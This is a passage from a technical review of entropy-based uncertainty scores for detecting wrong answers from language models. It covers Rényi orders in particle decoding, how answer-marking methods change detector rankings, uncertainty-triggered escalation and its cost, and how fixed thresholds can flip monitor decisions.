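*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the Rényi order, but for tokens rather than groups of answers. It studies particle decoding, a way of generating text that extends many partial answers (the particles) in parallel, one token at a time, and regularly copies the promising ones and drops the rest. At every step the model has already computed a probability for each possible next token. The researchers compute the Rényi entropy of these probabilities, combine it across the particles and add up the results over all steps. They can do this at any order from the same run with almost no extra computation.

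The table gives each score's AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right, on two sets of mathematics problems. Mean token entropy is the order-1 score divided by the number of steps.

| Problems and model | Order 1/2 | Order 1 | Order 4 | Log-probability of the answer | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.836 | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.714 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.850 | 0.821 | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.699 |
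| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.531 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.862 | 0.390 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.744 | 0.728 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.782 | 0.779 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.820 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.697 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.743 | 0.733 | 0.724 | 0.719 | 0.691 |

Order 1/2 beats order 1 in seven of the eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.029. At infinite order, which uses only the most likely token, AUROC on MATH500 drops to between 0.615 and 0.769. Order 1/4 is also too low to work well, because thousands of very unlikely tokens dominate the score, so it measures little more than the answer's length. When the order is chosen using any seven of the cases, the choice for the eighth is always 1/2, so the preference for 1/2 does not come from tuning on the test itself.

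There is also a theoretical reason for using order 1/2. Suppose someone tries to guess the model's next token by drawing tokens at random, from a distribution of their choice, until one matches. The smallest possible average number of draws is the Hill number of order 1/2, (Σ √pᵢ)². Order 1/2 therefore measures search effort, much as the largest share measures the chance of error.

Dividing by length matters more than the choice of order. On MATH500 it lowers the AUROC of the order-1 score by 0.11 to 0.48, but on GSM8K it raises the AUROC for two of the four models.

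These results do not show that order 1/2 would be best for groups of sampled answers. A list of next-token probabilities has tens of thousands of entries, many tiny, whereas no group in a sample of ten answers can have a share below 0.1. But none of the comparisons of order supports using order 2 or above.

### How researchers mark the answers

To calculate AUROC, researchers need to know which answers were right. Many compare each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words they share. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated the same detectors using a language model as the judge instead of ROUGE-L. The table gives mean AUROC over three datasets.

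| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

For Llama, effective rank comes first of the four under ROUGE-L and last under the judge, while semantic entropy moves from third to first. The largest single change is for perplexity (a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens) with Mistral on one dataset, where AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this as a drop of 45.9 per cent, which is the change divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31 per cent.

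The judge is more reliable than ROUGE-L. On 200 answers that human annotators also marked, its agreement with them was 0.72, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many answers on which the two methods conflicted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary answers.

How answers are marked can therefore change results much more than the choice of concentration measure. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge changed the mean AUROC of effective rank by 0.13 to 0.15, while orders 1/2 and 1 differed by at most 0.03 in particle decoding. Wang and colleagues marked answers by ROUGE-L, and their lead over semantic entropy was less than 0.01. *The Illusion of Progress* adapted effective rank, so its figures do not apply directly to their results, but a lead that small is unlikely to be reliable. McCabe and colleagues used a judge, so their ranking is more secure on this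 point.

Flawed benchmarks can also make detectors look better than they are. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on 12 models. On some widely used benchmarks, a simple measure of text similarity detected hallucinations almost perfectly without using any information from inside the model. When they controlled for such flaws, most established detectors performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two classifiers trained on the models' internal activations.

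### Scores that stop or redirect a model

Several systems from 2026 act on these scores automatically. In *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), generation stops when next-token entropy exceeds a threshold, and an extra reasoning procedure takes over. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes agents that first try to solve a task alone and call a search engine or other tool only if their uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

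*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supervising agent that re-prompts its subordinates when their answers are too uncertain. The baseline run used a semantic entropy threshold of 1.1, and accuracy broadly rose as the threshold fell. This is weak evidence that entropy identifies the right answers to retry, because a lower threshold also causes more retries, which could raise accuracy by themselves.

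Other systems pass hard questions to a larger model. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, sampled ten answers to each question from a small model and used their semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass on. On GSM8K, entropy detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871, and escalating by entropy raised accuracy by up to nine points over escalating the same number of questions at random. But on a synthetic arithmetic test, a rule that only counted digits and operations in the question did as well as entropy.

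Sampling ten answers per question also costs money. Suppose an answer from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model, and the system sends a fraction r of questions to the large model. The system then spends 10 + rγ per question, measured in small-model answers. Sending every question to the large model costs γ per question, so the system saves money only if γ exceeds 10/(1 − r). If γ is 12, the system must send fewer than one question in six to the large model to save money, however good the uncertainty score is.

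Particle decoding can escalate with less computation, because its first run supplies both an answer and an uncertainty score. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran each problem with 8 particles and repeated the most uncertain ones with 64. On MATH500, repeating 60 per cent of problems matched the average accuracy of using 64 particles throughout, with 27.5 per cent fewer particles. Choosing the best fraction to repeat separately for each of three runs raised the average reduction to 34.2 per cent. On average, every uncertainty score they tried for selecting problems to repeat did better than choosing them at random.

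### Why fixed thresholds are more exposed

A threshold, unlike a ranking, depends on the scale of the score. For the unadjusted Saudi Arabia example, Vipulanandan and colleagues' table gives a semantic entropy of 0.22 using base-10 logarithms, which is equivalent to 0.52 nats or 0.75 bits. Counting the ten answers instead of adding up their probabilities gives 1.50 nats. A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 nats would therefore pass the question if it used probabilities but flag it if it used counts.

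Changing the order can also shift the scores, because Rényi entropy never rises as the order increases. At order 2, A has an entropy of 0.65 and B has 0.69, so a monitor that kept the threshold of 0.8 would flag neither.

Correcting for unseen meanings moves scores the other way. When ten answers fall into meaning groups of 8, 1 and 1, the plain entropy is 0.64, but the Chao-Shen correction raises it to 1.00. If the threshold stays the same, the monitor would flag this question, even though eight of the ten answers agree, and still pass a question whose answers split evenly between two meanings.

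Even the usual normalisation can move scores across a threshold. Pishehvar and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to make scores from different sample sizes comparable. Question A then scores 0.41 with ten answers. If twenty answers fell into groups with the same shares, it would score 0.31, although the model would be just as uncertain.

A developer can fix all these problems of scale by setting a new threshold for each measure, for example one that flags the same fraction of questions. But two measures can still rank a pair of questions in opposite orders. These reversals are hard to see in a benchmark's AUROC, which averages over every pair of a right and a wrong answer. With 500 of each, reversing one pair changes AUROC by only 0.000004. In a deployed monitor, a reversal across the threshold changes which of the two questions is flagged.

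The next table compares the entropy threshold of 0.8 with a rule that flags a question if fewer than 70 per cent of the answers agree.

| Group sizes | Entropy | Largest share | Entropy above 0.8 | Largest share below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 | pass | pass |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.802 | 0.7 | flag | pass |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 0.7 | flag | pass |
| 6, 4 | 0.67 | 0.6 | pass | flag |
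| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | pass | flag |

With ten answers, the entropy rule's result depends almost entirely on the number of groups. The rule passes every split into one or two groups and flags every split into three or more, except for groups of 8, 1 and 1. Someone who chose 0.8 as a moderate level of uncertainty would probably not expect this.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) has a similar case with five answers. Its system passes a multiple-choice question from a small Qwen model to a larger one if semantic entropy exceeds 1.343 bits. In one example, the small model answered D, A, B, D and C, which gives 1.92 bits, and the larger model then answered correctly. A 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 3–1–1 split has 1.37, so the system escalates any question that gets three or more different answers. Gini impurity with a threshold of 0.5 would make the same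 decisions, because it ranks the possible splits of five answers in the same order as entropy.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, replace raw thresholds with percentiles. They collect the entropies of all tokens in answers known to be correct. For a new answer, they compute the fraction of these reference values below its mean token entropy and the fraction below its maximum. The score is the geometric mean of the two fractions, so 0.80 and 0.99 give 0.89. In tests on ten models and eight datasets, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that need several answers per question, and the researchers say its thresholds carry over between models and tasks.

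Percentiles make scales comparable, but they cannot be used to determine whether A or B is more uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests investigating Rényi entropy, Tsallis entropy and the sum of squared shares as alternatives to Shannon entropy for agents. Apart from scale and direction, these three differ only in their order, so only the order needs testing. For semantic entropy, researchers can recompute every decision at another order from the stored group sizes, without sampling new answers.
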